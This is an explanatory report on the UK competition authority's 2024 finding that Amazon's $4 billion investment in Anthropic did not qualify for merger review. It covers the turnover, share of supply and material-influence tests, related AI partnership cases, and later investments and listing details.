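# The UK competition authority's inquiry into Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic

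## Amazon's investment, UK merger law and the course of the inquiry

On 27 September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Amazon's $4 billion investment in the AI developer Anthropic did not qualify for review under UK merger law. The deal met neither of the law's two size tests, so the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had gained influence over Anthropic and did not assess the deal's effect on competition.

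Amazon, a US company with worldwide turnover of $575 billion in 2023, had several AI businesses alongside its retail operations. It developed its own foundation models (large AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses) under the name Titan. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sold the computing capacity, or compute, that developers need to train and run such models. AWS also ran Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives business customers access to models from a range of developers, including Amazon.

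Anthropic, a San Francisco company, develops the Claude family of foundation models. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had both worked at OpenAI, co-founded it in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a form of Delaware company that has a stated public purpose as well as duties to its shareholders. Its investors included Google's parent, Alphabet, and the venture capital firms Menlo Ventures and Spark Capital. The CMA examined Alphabet's partnership with Anthropic in a separate case, *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024), with the same outcome. Anthropic bought compute from Amazon, supplied models to Amazon's Bedrock service and competed with Amazon's Titan models.

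The CMA is responsible for competition across the UK economy. Ministers can intervene in a few kinds of merger, such as those involving newspapers or the stability of the financial system, but otherwise the CMA decides merger cases independently of government.

### The terms of the deal

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), its decision with the companies' confidential details removed, is the fullest public account of the deal. Amazon paid $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024. Both payments were for convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, although news reports at the time described the first as an equity stake. The notes could convert only in certain circumstances and only into non-voting shares, so Amazon had no shareholder votes in Anthropic and would not gain any by converting them.

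Three commercial agreements accompanied the investment. Under the first, AWS supplied Anthropic with compute and became its primary cloud provider. Anthropic was to build, train and deploy future models on Trainium and Inferentia, AI chips that Amazon designs, and the companies agreed to work together on later versions. Amazon thereby gained a leading developer as a user of its chips when Nvidia dominated the supply. The CMA obtained the percentage of Anthropic's 2023 compute that came from AWS, but the figure is redacted in the published text.

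Under the second agreement, Anthropic made a long-term commitment to offer current and future Claude models to AWS customers through Bedrock. When Amazon announced the collaboration in September 2023, it said AWS customers would also get early access to features for customising the models with their own data. Under the third agreement, Anthropic licensed its models to Amazon, whose engineers could use them to improve existing products and build new ones across the company.

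None of the three was exclusive. Anthropic could and did buy compute elsewhere and sell Claude through other channels, such as Google's cloud. Amazon obtained some further contractual rights over significant business decisions at Anthropic, which bear on the question of influence. Amazon later announced another $4 billion investment in Anthropic, but the CMA's decision covers only the first.

### The three conditions for a merger review

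The CMA can review a deal as a merger only if the deal creates a "relevant merger situation" under the Enterprise Act 2002. The term covers much more than takeovers. A minority shareholding, a transfer of staff or an outsourcing contract can qualify. *Mergers* (2025), the CMA's guidance on jurisdiction and procedure, stresses that a deal must meet all three of the Act's conditions to qualify.

First, two or more businesses must cease to be distinct, which means that they come under common ownership or control. The Act recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, normally a majority of the votes. The next is de facto control, where an investor determines the company's policy in practice without a majority. The lowest is material influence, where the investor can materially influence the company's policy on how it behaves in the market but cannot dictate it. Because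 Amazon had no votes, it could realistically have come within the Act only at this lowest level.

Second, the deal must be large enough in UK terms. At the time, a deal met this condition if the acquired business had UK turnover above £70 million (the turnover test), or if the two parties together supplied or acquired at least 25% of some kind of goods or services in the UK and the deal increased that share (the share of supply test).

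Third, if the deal has already completed, the CMA must act within four months to refer it for an in-depth investigation. Under section 24 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*, this period starts when the businesses cease to be distinct or, if later, when the CMA learns the "material facts" or those facts become public, which the Act defines as "generally known or readily ascertainable". Companies therefore cannot wait out the deadline by keeping a deal quiet, but they can limit the period of uncertainty by announcing it openly.

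The CMA (2025) interprets "material facts" narrowly in its guidance on how it finds mergers, as the identity of the parties and whether the deal has completed. It normally treats these facts as public once the UK national or trade press has covered them and the buyer has posted a press release on its website.

That works well for the purchase of a whole company, which completes on a known day. It is harder to apply to an investment like Amazon's, because any material influence Amazon gained may have come from a combination of contract terms, not all of which were in the press releases. The date Amazon disclosed its contractual rights therefore matters, and the CMA's decision records it as 18 April 2024. Four months from that date would end in mid-August. The CMA's invitation to comment, *Amazon.com, Inc’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), dates the second payment to 27 March, and four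 months from then would end in late July. Both periods end before 4 October, the CMA's eventual deadline for deciding on a reference.

Section 25 of the Act, as in force since January 2025 and reproduced in Better Regulation's *Extension of time-limits*, allows the CMA and the companies to agree to extend the four-month period by up to 20 working days. The CMA can also extend the period on its own if a company has not complied with a formal demand for information, until the company complies. The published decision contains no finding on when the four months began in this case or whether anyone extended them. The deal had failed the second condition, so the CMA did not need to rule on the third.

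To send a deal to an in-depth investigation, the CMA must believe both that a relevant merger situation exists or may exist, and that the result is or may be a "substantial lessening of competition" in a UK market. The first condition determines whether the CMA has any power over the deal, and only the second concerns harm.

### How an unnotified deal came before the CMA

Neither Amazon nor Anthropic had to notify the CMA of the investment. According to the CMA's website, notification is voluntary in the UK, even for deals that meet all the legal criteria for review. Companies that don't notify the CMA take a risk, because it can investigate a deal after it has completed.

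The CMA's mergers intelligence staff look for such deals in the news and other sources and bring candidates to a weekly committee. The CMA opens an investigation if it sees "a reasonable chance" that the deal will meet the test for an in-depth review. This bar is deliberately lower than the test itself, so some investigations will end with the CMA finding that it had no jurisdiction. According to the CMA's *Annual merger investigation outcomes*, it considered 1,037 mergers in 2024, investigated 38 at Phase 1, the first formal stage of review, and took 5 on to Phase 2, the in-depth stage.

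*AI Foundation Models*, a CMA policy paper of 11 April 2024, largely explains why this deal was among the 38. In it, the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Nvidia. It feared that these companies could use such arrangements to neutralise possible competitors, including ones whose prospects were still uncertain. It also suspected that companies had designed some of the arrangements to stay outside merger control. But it acknowledged that partnerships might be essential to the success of independent developers and said it would judge each on its facts.

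The CMA then promised to step up its use of merger powers, partly to find out which types of partnership the merger rules cover. It said it would be more concerned about partnerships that involved power over an essential input for developers, highly capable models, power in the markets where companies deploy the models, or influence by one partner over the other's development or deployment of models. The CMA had not found that Amazon's deal had these features, but the deal understandably drew attention, since Amazon sold compute, Anthropic's newest models were competing with the best available, and Bedrock was a route to business customers.

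### From enquiry letter to decision

The inquiry began before the paper came out. On 8 April 2024 the CMA sent an enquiry letter, its usual first step with a completed deal that nobody has notified. Amazon disclosed its contractual rights on 18 April and answered further questions on 2 May, the same day Anthropic supplied its UK turnover. On 3 May Amazon filed a separate submission arguing that its "Minority Investment" did not create a relevant merger situation.

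On 24 April, the CMA made the inquiry public with an invitation to comment, open until 9 May. It asked anyone with an interest whether the partnership had created a relevant merger situation and, if so, how it might affect competition in the UK. These questions follow the two halves of the statutory test. The CMA (2024) issued similar invitations that day on Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral AI and on its hiring of staff from another developer, Inflection AI. It said that an invitation does not start a Phase 1 review or necessarily mean that the CMA has jurisdiction.

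The CMA then gathered information for more than three months. SCL's *CMA seeks views on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024) explains that lawyers call this period pre-notification. They use the name even when, as here, nobody has notified the CMA of a deal. On 29 May the CMA served Anthropic with a formal notice under section 109 of the Act, which lets it demand information and documents. Anthropic's response in June included its worldwide turnover and the share of its compute that it bought from AWS. The CMA also sought information from third parties to estimate shares of supply.

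On 8 August the CMA announced, in its notice *Amazon.com, Inc’s Partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), that it had enough information to begin Phase 1. The 40 working days allowed for that stage started on 9 August and were due to end on 4 October.

*Amazon's $4 billion investment in AI firm Anthropic faces UK merger investigation*, a CNBC story carried by NECN, reports that Amazon was "disappointed". The company said that the collaboration raised no competition concerns and did not meet the CMA's threshold for review. It also said that it had no board seat or decision-making power at Anthropic, and that Anthropic remained free to work with other providers.

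The CMA announced its decision on 27 September, a week early, with a short summary, and published the full text on 17 October. Amazon welcomed what it called the CMA's acknowledgement of "its lack of jurisdiction regarding this collaboration", and said that its investment in Anthropic was helping to bring entry and competition to generative AI. In August, Amazon had made one claim about the threshold and another about competition. The CMA's decision supports the first claim, but the CMA made no finding on the second.

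### What "found not to qualify" means

The CMA calls this outcome "found not to qualify". Its stock exchange announcement, *Amazon/Anthropic FNTQ* (2024), states that, on the information then available, the partnership "does not qualify for investigation under the merger provisions" of the Act. The CMA therefore did not reach the second half of the statutory test.

Much of the press misreported the CMA's decision. ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance* reported that the CMA had "cleared" the deal, though it correctly gave Anthropic's revenue and the companies' combined market share as the grounds. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UK Clears Amazon's AI Partnership with Anthropic* went further and reported that the CMA would not refer the partnership because it "did not raise competition concerns". The most misleading was PYMNTS's headline, *UK's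 CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won't Lessen Competition in AI*. The CMA's reasons, which the article itself quotes, include no such finding.

In UK merger practice, clearing a deal is different from finding that it does not qualify for review. When the CMA clears a deal unconditionally at Phase 1, it has accepted that it may review the deal, has examined the likely effect on competition and has found no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening. The law firm Macfarlanes' *The year in UK mergers* lists the two outcomes separately. Of the 41 Phase 1 inquiries it counts as ending in 2024/25, 21 were unconditional clearances and 4 were deals found not to qualify. For Amazon and Anthropic, the immediate result was much the same as a clearance, since they could continue their partnership, but they had no CMA finding that it was harmless to competition.

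## Whether Amazon gained material influence over Anthropic

The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, but it set out the test it would have used. Between May 2024 and March 2025, it applied that test to three other partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. Comparing those decisions with the published description of Amazon's rights gives a rough idea of how strong the case for influence was.

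### How the CMA assesses material influence

An investor has material influence if it can materially influence a company's policy. The CMA takes "policy" to mean the management of the business, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial objectives. An investor can have material influence without using it, although evidence of use helps to prove it exists.

*Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA's decision on Google's stake in Anthropic, gives the fullest list of factors in these cases, starting with voting power. A shareholder with more than 25% of the votes can block a special resolution, which UK companies need for certain major changes. A smaller holding can have the same effect if other shareholders rarely vote. The CMA also considers board seats and special rights, such as a veto over strategic decisions.

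Influence can also come from outside the formal structure. Managers and other shareholders may defer to an investor with high standing and expertise in the industry. A company may become less willing to pursue a strategy that it expects to cause conflict with the investor. An investor may gain influence by being a supplier, customer or consultant to the company, or by providing money the company depends on. The CMA gives the example of a lender that could threaten to withdraw its loans unless the company follows a particular policy.

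The CMA weighs these factors together and gives none a fixed weight. It puts the commercial reality of a relationship ahead of its legal form, and accepts that it can't say categorically which arrangements will confer material influence. This makes the test hard to evade through clever drafting and its result hard to predict.

### Amazon's votes, board position and special rights

Amazon had no voting rights and, by its own account, no board seat, so its position was weak by the conventional measures of influence. Any influence it had as an investor would have had to come from its special rights.

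The CMA describes two of these in the full text of its decision. Amazon could consult with Anthropic's management and advise it on significant business issues, and it could raise its concerns about such issues with Anthropic. The published text omits the examples of significant issues and something else Anthropic had agreed to do. A third item in the list is blank.

The summary that the CMA published in September describes a right of first notification of "any potential change of control over Anthropic", which would give Amazon a set period to make a counteroffer. In the October version of the same paragraph, a blank replaces these words. The blank third item in the longer list is probably the same right, although the CMA doesn't confirm this. The CMA makes such deletions at the companies' request, but by October these words had been public for almost three weeks.

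Consultation lets Amazon regularly give management its views before important decisions, but management does not have to follow them. The notification right could affect who eventually owns Anthropic. As the September summary describes it, Amazon could not veto a sale or insist on buying at another bidder's price. But a rival considering a bid would know that Amazon would hear of it and could respond, and might decide not to bid. Anthropic would know this too, and if it therefore became less willing to consider a sale or a close alliance with one of Amazon's competitors, the right would affect its strategy even if Amazon never used it.

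The CMA said that rights of this sort could in principle contribute to a finding of material influence. It also noted that Amazon had "consistently stated" that it had no such influence, but did not say whether it believed Amazon.

### Dependence on Amazon for compute and distribution

Amazon was also Anthropic's main supplier of compute and one of the distributors of its models. In the Amazon decision, the CMA repeated the test for such relationships that it had set out in May 2024, when it decided that Microsoft had not gained material influence over the French developer Mistral. Under this test, an agreement to supply compute or distribute a developer's models may confer material influence if it makes the developer dependent on the cloud company and that dependence enables the cloud company to influence the developer's commercial policy.

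A developer might buy nearly all its compute from one company without depending on it, because it could move elsewhere at a tolerable cost. Or it might be unable to move, but have a long contract that stops the supplier from using that dependence to pressure it. A large share of purchases is therefore evidence of dependence but does not prove influence.

In May 2024, respondents to the CMA's invitation to comment disagreed about whether Amazon had gained material influence over Anthropic. A coalition of civil society groups argued that Anthropic depended on AWS and that the arrangement was exclusive in practice, and cited Anthropic's commitment to use Amazon's chips. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body whose members include Amazon, said that Amazon held only a minority stake, that the agreements were not exclusive and that Anthropic had other partners.

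The coalition overstated its case on exclusivity, since Google was also supplying Anthropic with compute at the time, including its own AI chips, and selling Claude through its cloud. Its point about Amazon's chips is better. Engineers who tune their software for Trainium have to redo part of that work to run it on chips from Nvidia or Google, so each generation of models built on Trainium can make leaving Amazon more expensive. The added cost depends on how much of its software Anthropic kept portable, which is not public.

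The CCIA's first two arguments are weaker than they look. The law includes material influence to catch investors with minority stakes, and the CMA later said in the Google case that an investor can have influence without exclusivity. The CCIA's third argument, that Anthropic had other partners, is much stronger and became central to the CMA's reasoning about Google.

### Why the CMA found that Google had no material influence

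Google's arrangements with Anthropic closely resembled Amazon's. Google had non-voting shares and convertible notes, supplied compute and distributed Claude on its Vertex AI platform. It also had consultation rights under a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of these rights on 18 April 2024, through the Amazon inquiry. In November 2024 it found that none of this gave Google material influence over Anthropic.

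The CMA first looked at Google's formal rights. Google had no votes and no right to appoint directors. The CMA also checked whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, had links to Google. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no trustee worked or had ever worked at Google.

The CMA accepted that consultation rights could be a means of influence. But it thought Google was unlikely to gain material influence from these rights alone, because other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights and their interests might not align with Google's. It reasoned similarly about Google's expertise. Google was strong throughout the industry, but other investors, including Amazon, also had considerable standing and knowledge.

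The CMA found that Anthropic appeared to have arranged its business to avoid depending on a single supplier. It bought compute from both Amazon and Google, sold its models through several channels and continued to raise money from various investors. None of the agreements required Google's consent to a course of action.

The CMA also read many of the companies' internal documents. They showed frequent contact, mostly technical and about carrying out the compute and distribution agreements. The CMA found no sign that Google was trying to steer Anthropic's commercial policy or that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests. This is probably the most persuasive part of the decision, since the contracts alone could not have shown how the companies dealt with each other day to day.

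### How far this reasoning carries over to Amazon

Much of the CMA's reasoning about Google's influence over Anthropic also applies to Amazon. Neither company had votes, and in 2024 Amazon held only notes, while Google already held shares. The published descriptions of their consultation rights are nearly identical. If Amazon's presence diluted Google's influence, the reverse should also have been true. The comparison is less certain for Amazon's notification right, because the CMA redacted two of the three rights it listed for Google, which may or may not have included an equivalent.

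The CMA's reasoning on compute is harder to apply to Amazon. It found that Anthropic did not depend on Google partly because Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider, but that same fact is evidence that Anthropic depended on Amazon. Google's presence was evidence that Anthropic had an alternative, but a smaller supplier is a good alternative only if it can expand quickly, and developers were competing for scarce chips at the time. The redacted purchase figures therefore matter, because Anthropic would depend far more on a primary supplier that provided 95% of its compute than on one that provided 55%.

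The evidence from internal documents concerned Google's dealings with Anthropic, so it doesn't apply to Amazon, and the CMA published no comparable finding about Amazon. Amazon and Anthropic had agreed to work together on future Trainium chips, so internal documents about their dealings would presumably have shown a good deal of technical contact. Outsiders can't tell whether they would have shown anything more.

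Financial dependence was a weaker argument in Amazon's case. Amazon had paid the full $4 billion by the end of March 2024, so it had no instalment left to withhold. Anthropic could also turn to other investors.

In March 2025, the CMA found that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. Microsoft had been OpenAI's largest backer since 2019 and, for most of that time, its exclusive cloud provider. Anthropic, by contrast, always had a second large cloud company as both supplier and investor. On the 2024 facts, Amazon's influence over Anthropic was therefore probably greater than Google's but less than Microsoft's over OpenAI. A finding of material influence was plausible, but it would have depended heavily on how hard it was for Anthropic to move its work off AWS.

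### Amazon's investments and stake since the decision

Amazon has since invested much more in Anthropic. It had put in $8 billion by April 2026, when it announced another $5 billion and up to $20 billion more, subject to "certain commercial milestones". According to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*, Amazon's quarterly filing shows that it invested $10 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so it must have paid $5 billion on top of the initial $5 billion by the end of June. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives the total from the same filing as $18 billion.

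The terms of the April investment suggest that Amazon had some bargaining power. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon invested at a valuation of $350 billion, when investors had bought in at $380 billion in February and others were offering to invest at more than $800 billion. But a good price doesn't show that Amazon had influence over Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic was also getting a large supply of chips in the deal.

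The form of the investment has changed too. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon had converted some of its notes into non-voting preferred stock. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. In *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, Lichtenberg (2026) cites the final prospectus, which puts Amazon's holding after the listing at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in non-voting stock. Anthropic (2026) says that the underwriters used their option to buy 147 million additional shares, but these are only about 1% of the company and could have diluted Amazon's percentage only slightly.

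Amazon still holds unconverted notes that would take its stake to 23.6%, but the notes can convert only while it owns 12% or less. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon chose not to waive this cap for the listing, so it seems Amazon can waive the cap whenever it wants.

Under the CMA's test, a bigger economic stake gives Anthropic's managers more reason to care what Amazon thinks, but the new voting structure gives them less. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before listing, states that a company formed by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Amazon's class of stock, Class N, has no votes except where the law requires them. An amended filing, *S-1/A-3*, states that Class N shares generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an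 unaffiliated buyer.

Anthropic also has far more alternative sources of money than it did in 2024. It raised $65 billion in a single private round in May 2026, and Lichtenberg puts the expected proceeds of the share offering at $81.3 billion. Amazon's $18 billion is modest by comparison. But Amazon's future payments seem to depend partly on computing capacity, which would link its role as investor to its role as supplier. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the terms Anthropic blacked out in its filing include the "capacity units" behind Amazon's money. Unlike in March 2024, Amazon also has money left to withhold, although contractual milestones leave it less discretion than a lender who can call in a loan at will.

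It is unclear whether Amazon still has its 2024 rights to consult management and to hear first about a change of control. Investors often lose such rights when a company lists. If Amazon has kept the notification right, it matters less than before, because nobody can now win a shareholder vote on a takeover against the founders' wishes.

### Anthropic's compute commitments

Anthropic has committed to spend heavily with Amazon, but even more with other suppliers. It must pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus as quoted by Lichtenberg. The minimum for Google is $121.3 billion by July 2033. Averaged over each contract, that is about $11 billion a year for Amazon and $16.5 billion for Google. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds $44.9 billion for Microsoft, which was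 not among Anthropic's main suppliers in 2024. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments to all suppliers at $895.4 billion, so Amazon's minimum is about 12% of the total.

When the CMA considered Google's influence in 2024, it could point to Amazon as Anthropic's larger supplier. Google is now the larger of the two by minimum spending, which weakens the argument that sets Amazon's position apart from Google's. Actual use may differ from these minimums, however, and Amazon still describes itself as Anthropic's "primary training and cloud provider".

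Anthropic must pay Amazon under their ten-year contract even if it leaves, which makes a threat to take its business elsewhere less credible. But the contract's length also makes it harder for Amazon to threaten to cut off supply. Anthropic still warns investors in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own needs, or those of other customers, ahead of Anthropic's.

The technical relationship has also deepened. The April agreement covers up to 5 gigawatts of capacity and three generations of Trainium chips, with an option to buy later ones. Anthropic trains and runs models on Project Rainier, an AWS cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. Amazon says the two engineering teams talk almost daily, including about the architecture of future chips. In the Google case, the CMA did not regard technical contact as influence over commercial policy, and Anthropic seems to influence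 Amazon's chip design largely without the reverse being true. The joint work is more relevant because it probably makes it harder for Anthropic to switch to other chips.

Anthropic's dependence has grown most clearly in distribution. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic discloses in the prospectus that these arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". A supplier that competes with Anthropic's models and can see its prices has an advantage, and Anthropic would risk losing a large part of its sales if it offended that supplier. However, the 44% covers three rival companies, and each gives Anthropic some protection against the other two.

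The changes since 2024 make Anthropic more dependent on large cloud companies as a group but less dependent on Amazon. The CMA's test concerns the influence of a particular investor, so on balance a finding against Amazon looks harder to reach now than in 2024.

Whether Amazon had material influence in 2024 remains unanswered, and it affects how the law would treat these later deals. A move to a higher level of control can be a new merger, but growing influence within the same level normally is not. This is why the CMA asked in the OpenAI case whether Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control. If Amazon already had material influence in 2024, its later investments would normally count as a new merger only if they gave it de facto control, which is very hard to argue when the founders hold most of the votes. If Amazon did not have material influence then, the April 2026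 deal could have created it, and the CMA would normally have had until late August 2026 to refer that deal for an in-depth investigation.

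## The turnover and share of supply tests

Amazon's investment had to meet only one of the two size tests for the CMA to consider the question of influence. It met neither, so the case ended. The CMA gave its reasons in two short paragraphs, but its guidance and decisions in other cases make the result easier to understand.

### The turnover test

The turnover test measures the UK sales of the business that changes hands. According to the CMA's guidance, the calculation adds up the UK turnover of all the businesses that cease to be distinct, then deducts the turnover of any that stay under the same ownership and control. Amazon's ownership did not change, so only Anthropic's UK turnover counted. Amazon's worldwide turnover of $575 billion therefore made no difference. The $4 billion it paid made no difference either, because the UK has no threshold based on the price of a deal.

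Sales generally count as UK turnover if the customer is in the UK. The relevant period is the last business year before the deal completes, which here was 2023. The CMA normally relies on the latest accounts and adjusts them only for significant later changes, such as the sale of part of the business. Winning new customers rarely counts as such a change. Relying on past accounts makes the test predictable, but it can badly understate the size of a fast-growing company. Anthropic released its Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models in 2024, after the year that counted but before the CMA's decision.

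The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and removed the exact figure from the published text. The threshold is about $88 million at the rate the CMA used in its later decision on Google, £0.7911 to the dollar. Amazon therefore paid at least 45 times Anthropic's UK turnover of the previous year for only a minority interest.

### How the share of supply test works

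A deal can meet the share of supply test even if the acquired business has almost no UK turnover. Both companies must supply, or both must acquire, the same kind of goods or services, and their combined share must be at least 25%. The increment is the amount the deal adds to the share one of them already had.

If a company with 24% of UK sales of some product buys a company with 2%, the deal meets the share of supply test because the combined share is 26%, although neither company had 25% alone. If a company with 40% buys a business that doesn't sell the product, the deal doesn't meet the test because the buyer's share doesn't increase. This is true even if the acquired business makes a component that all the buyer's competitors need. The test therefore cannot catch a purely vertical deal, in which the companies work at different stages of a supply chain and do not overlap.

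Within these limits the CMA has a lot of freedom. It can use any reasonable description of the goods or services, even one that doesn't match an economist's definition of a market. It can measure shares by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers or some other criterion. When the drug company Roche bought Spark Therapeutics, for example, the CMA counted employees because the overlap was mainly in research, and it used patents as an alternative measure. Companies complain that this makes the test hard to predict, and the law firm Ashurst reports that the government promised in October 2025 to consult on making it more certain.

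The leading case on the CMA's freedom in applying the share of supply test is *Sabre Corporation v Competition and Markets Authority* (2021), decided by the Competition Appeal Tribunal, the specialist court that hears challenges to merger decisions. Sabre, a US company that supplies software to airlines and travel agents, agreed in 2018 to buy Farelogix, a smaller US company, for about $360 million. Farelogix had worldwide turnover of £31.2 million and no material turnover in the UK. The CMA nevertheless found that the deal met the test, and prohibited the deal in April 2020. The companies abandoned it, but Sabre still asked the Tribunal to quash the decision.

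Sabre already had at least 25% of the services in the CMA's chosen category, so the deal met the test if Farelogix added anything in the UK. To show that it did, the CMA relied on an agreement between Farelogix and British Airways to connect their computer systems. Bristows' *Team CMA*, a law firm's commentary on the case, puts Farelogix's share at less than 1% and reports Sabre's argument that the increment was below 0.001%.

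The Competition Appeal Tribunal unanimously dismissed all four of Sabre's grounds. It held that there is no minimum increment and that the CMA doesn't always have to quantify it. A contractual right to payment could be enough to show that Farelogix's services had a value. But the Tribunal limited the CMA's choice of category. The overlap must create enough prospect of a competition concern to be worth investigating, so the CMA could not, for instance, group two unrelated products under a contrived label to reach 25%.

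Since this judgment, the increment requirement has rarely been much of an obstacle when two companies overlap. The 25% share is harder to reach, and usually requires at least one of them to already be a large supplier of something they both sell.

### Why Amazon and Anthropic fell short

Amazon and Anthropic told the CMA that they did not have a 25% share of supply. The CMA collected data from both companies and from third parties. It tried "various descriptions of goods and services" and "various measures of share of supply", and found no basis on which the deal met the test. It did not name these descriptions or measures or publish any shares, so outsiders can't tell how close the deal came to meeting the test. But the CMA only needed to believe that the deal *might* meet it, so the result suggests the deal was not a borderline case.

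In its response to the invitation to comment, the CCIA had argued that there was no category in which the companies had a 25% share and the deal increased it. It accepted that AWS might have more than 25% of public cloud services, but said Anthropic added nothing to that share because it did not sell cloud services and nobody expected it to start. It thought the two companies overlapped only in foundation models, where the CMA had identified more than 300 competitors. The CCIA considered it implausible that Amazon's Titan and Anthropic's Claude together had 25% by revenue, users or computing power.

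The CCIA's argument about the cloud is sound, since a high share does not meet the share of supply test unless the deal increases it. The number of competitors is much weaker evidence, because a few models can account for most use, however many others exist. The CCIA also missed an overlap, since Amazon and Anthropic competed for some of the same business customers. In the Google case, the CMA noted that Google, through its Vertex AI platform, and Anthropic both supplied models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers' software send requests to a model. Amazon's Bedrock provides the same kind of access.

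This overlap probably didn't help the CMA, because Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also sold access to models. A broader category might have included more of AWS's sales, but the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) suggests that this would not have been enough either. It divides cloud services into infrastructure (raw processing, storage and networking) and platform services, which customers use to build and run applications. Access to models through Bedrock arguably belongs with platform services, where AWS's share was only 10–20%. AWS had a 30–40% share of infrastructure, but Anthropic did not supply any.

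### How Microsoft's deal with Inflection met the test

Three weeks before its Amazon decision, the CMA found that it could review a deal involving a much weaker developer. *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) concerns agreements from March 2024. Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection AI, the developer of the chatbot Pi, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The CMA decided that Microsoft had acquired a business, made up of the team and its know-how, the licence and other assets.

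This business failed the turnover test, so the CMA applied the share of supply test. It chose AI chatbots as the category and measured shares by UK visits to the chatbots' websites in February 2024, the month before the deal, using estimates from the web analytics company SimilarWeb. Microsoft and Inflection had a combined share of 60–70%, of which Pi contributed 0–5%, so the deal met the test.

Nearly all of that share belonged to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because it considered that the 2019 investment had given Microsoft material influence over OpenAI. Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, had 0–5%. Without ChatGPT, the combined share would have been at most 10% and the deal would have failed the share of supply test.

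Microsoft argued that Inflection's former employees had no share of supply to bring with them, since Inflection had kept Pi. It also objected to the data, which left out mobile apps and the use of Copilot inside other Microsoft software. The data covered 14 chatbots, which Microsoft had picked on a best-efforts basis. The CMA accepted that the data had limitations but considered the data a reasonable proxy. This seems fair for a threshold of 25%. To reduce a share of 60–70% to 25%, the missing chatbots would have needed more than twice as many visits as ChatGPT, and the CMA thought it unlikely that they had that many.

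The same data help to explain why Amazon's deal did not meet the share of supply test. Claude had 0–5% of visits in February 2024 and 5–10% in March and April, and the list included no Amazon chatbot. Even Google and Anthropic together had at most 30%, and the CMA left open whether their deal met the test.

The share of supply test does not measure the importance of the acquired business. The CMA could therefore review Microsoft's deal but not Amazon's, even though Anthropic was one of the leading developers in the world and Inflection's chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots. Microsoft's deal met the test because Microsoft, through OpenAI, already had a very large share of something that Inflection also supplied. The CMA went on to find no realistic prospect that the loss of Pi would substantially lessen competition.

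### The same deal under the thresholds in force since 2025

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 changed the size tests from 1 January 2025. According to the CMA's *Mergers guidance on jurisdiction and procedure* (2025), the new thresholds apply to completed deals only if they completed on or after that date. The old thresholds therefore still apply to Amazon's payments in 2023 and 2024, but the new ones could have produced a different result on the same facts.

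| Test | Threshold in 2024 | Threshold since 1 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | The acquired business has UK turnover above £70 million | The acquired business has UK turnover above £100 million |
| Share of supply | The parties have a combined share of at least 25%, with an increment | The same, and at least one party has UK turnover above £10 million |
| Hybrid | None | One party has a share of at least 33% and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a UK link |

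Anthropic's 2023 turnover was too low to meet the old turnover test, so it would also have been too low for the new one. The share of supply test would have had the same result, because its new £10 million condition exempts only deals between small companies, and Amazon's turnover is far above that amount.

The hybrid test is the important change because it requires neither an overlap nor an increment, so it can cover vertical deals, such as a cloud company's investment in a developer that buys its compute. In the hypothetical case of the company with a 40% share, the deal would now meet the test if the buyer had enough UK turnover and the acquired business had a link to the UK.

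Anthropic would easily have met the UK link condition. A company meets it by supplying goods or services to people in the UK, and Anthropic had UK sales in 2023.

Amazon would also have satisfied the turnover condition. The CMA found that customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in the UK in 2024. The bottom of the CMA's range for AWS's share in its weaker segment was 10%. If AWS had that share of total spending, its UK cloud revenue would have been about £1 billion, or three times the threshold. This estimate excludes Amazon's UK retail business.

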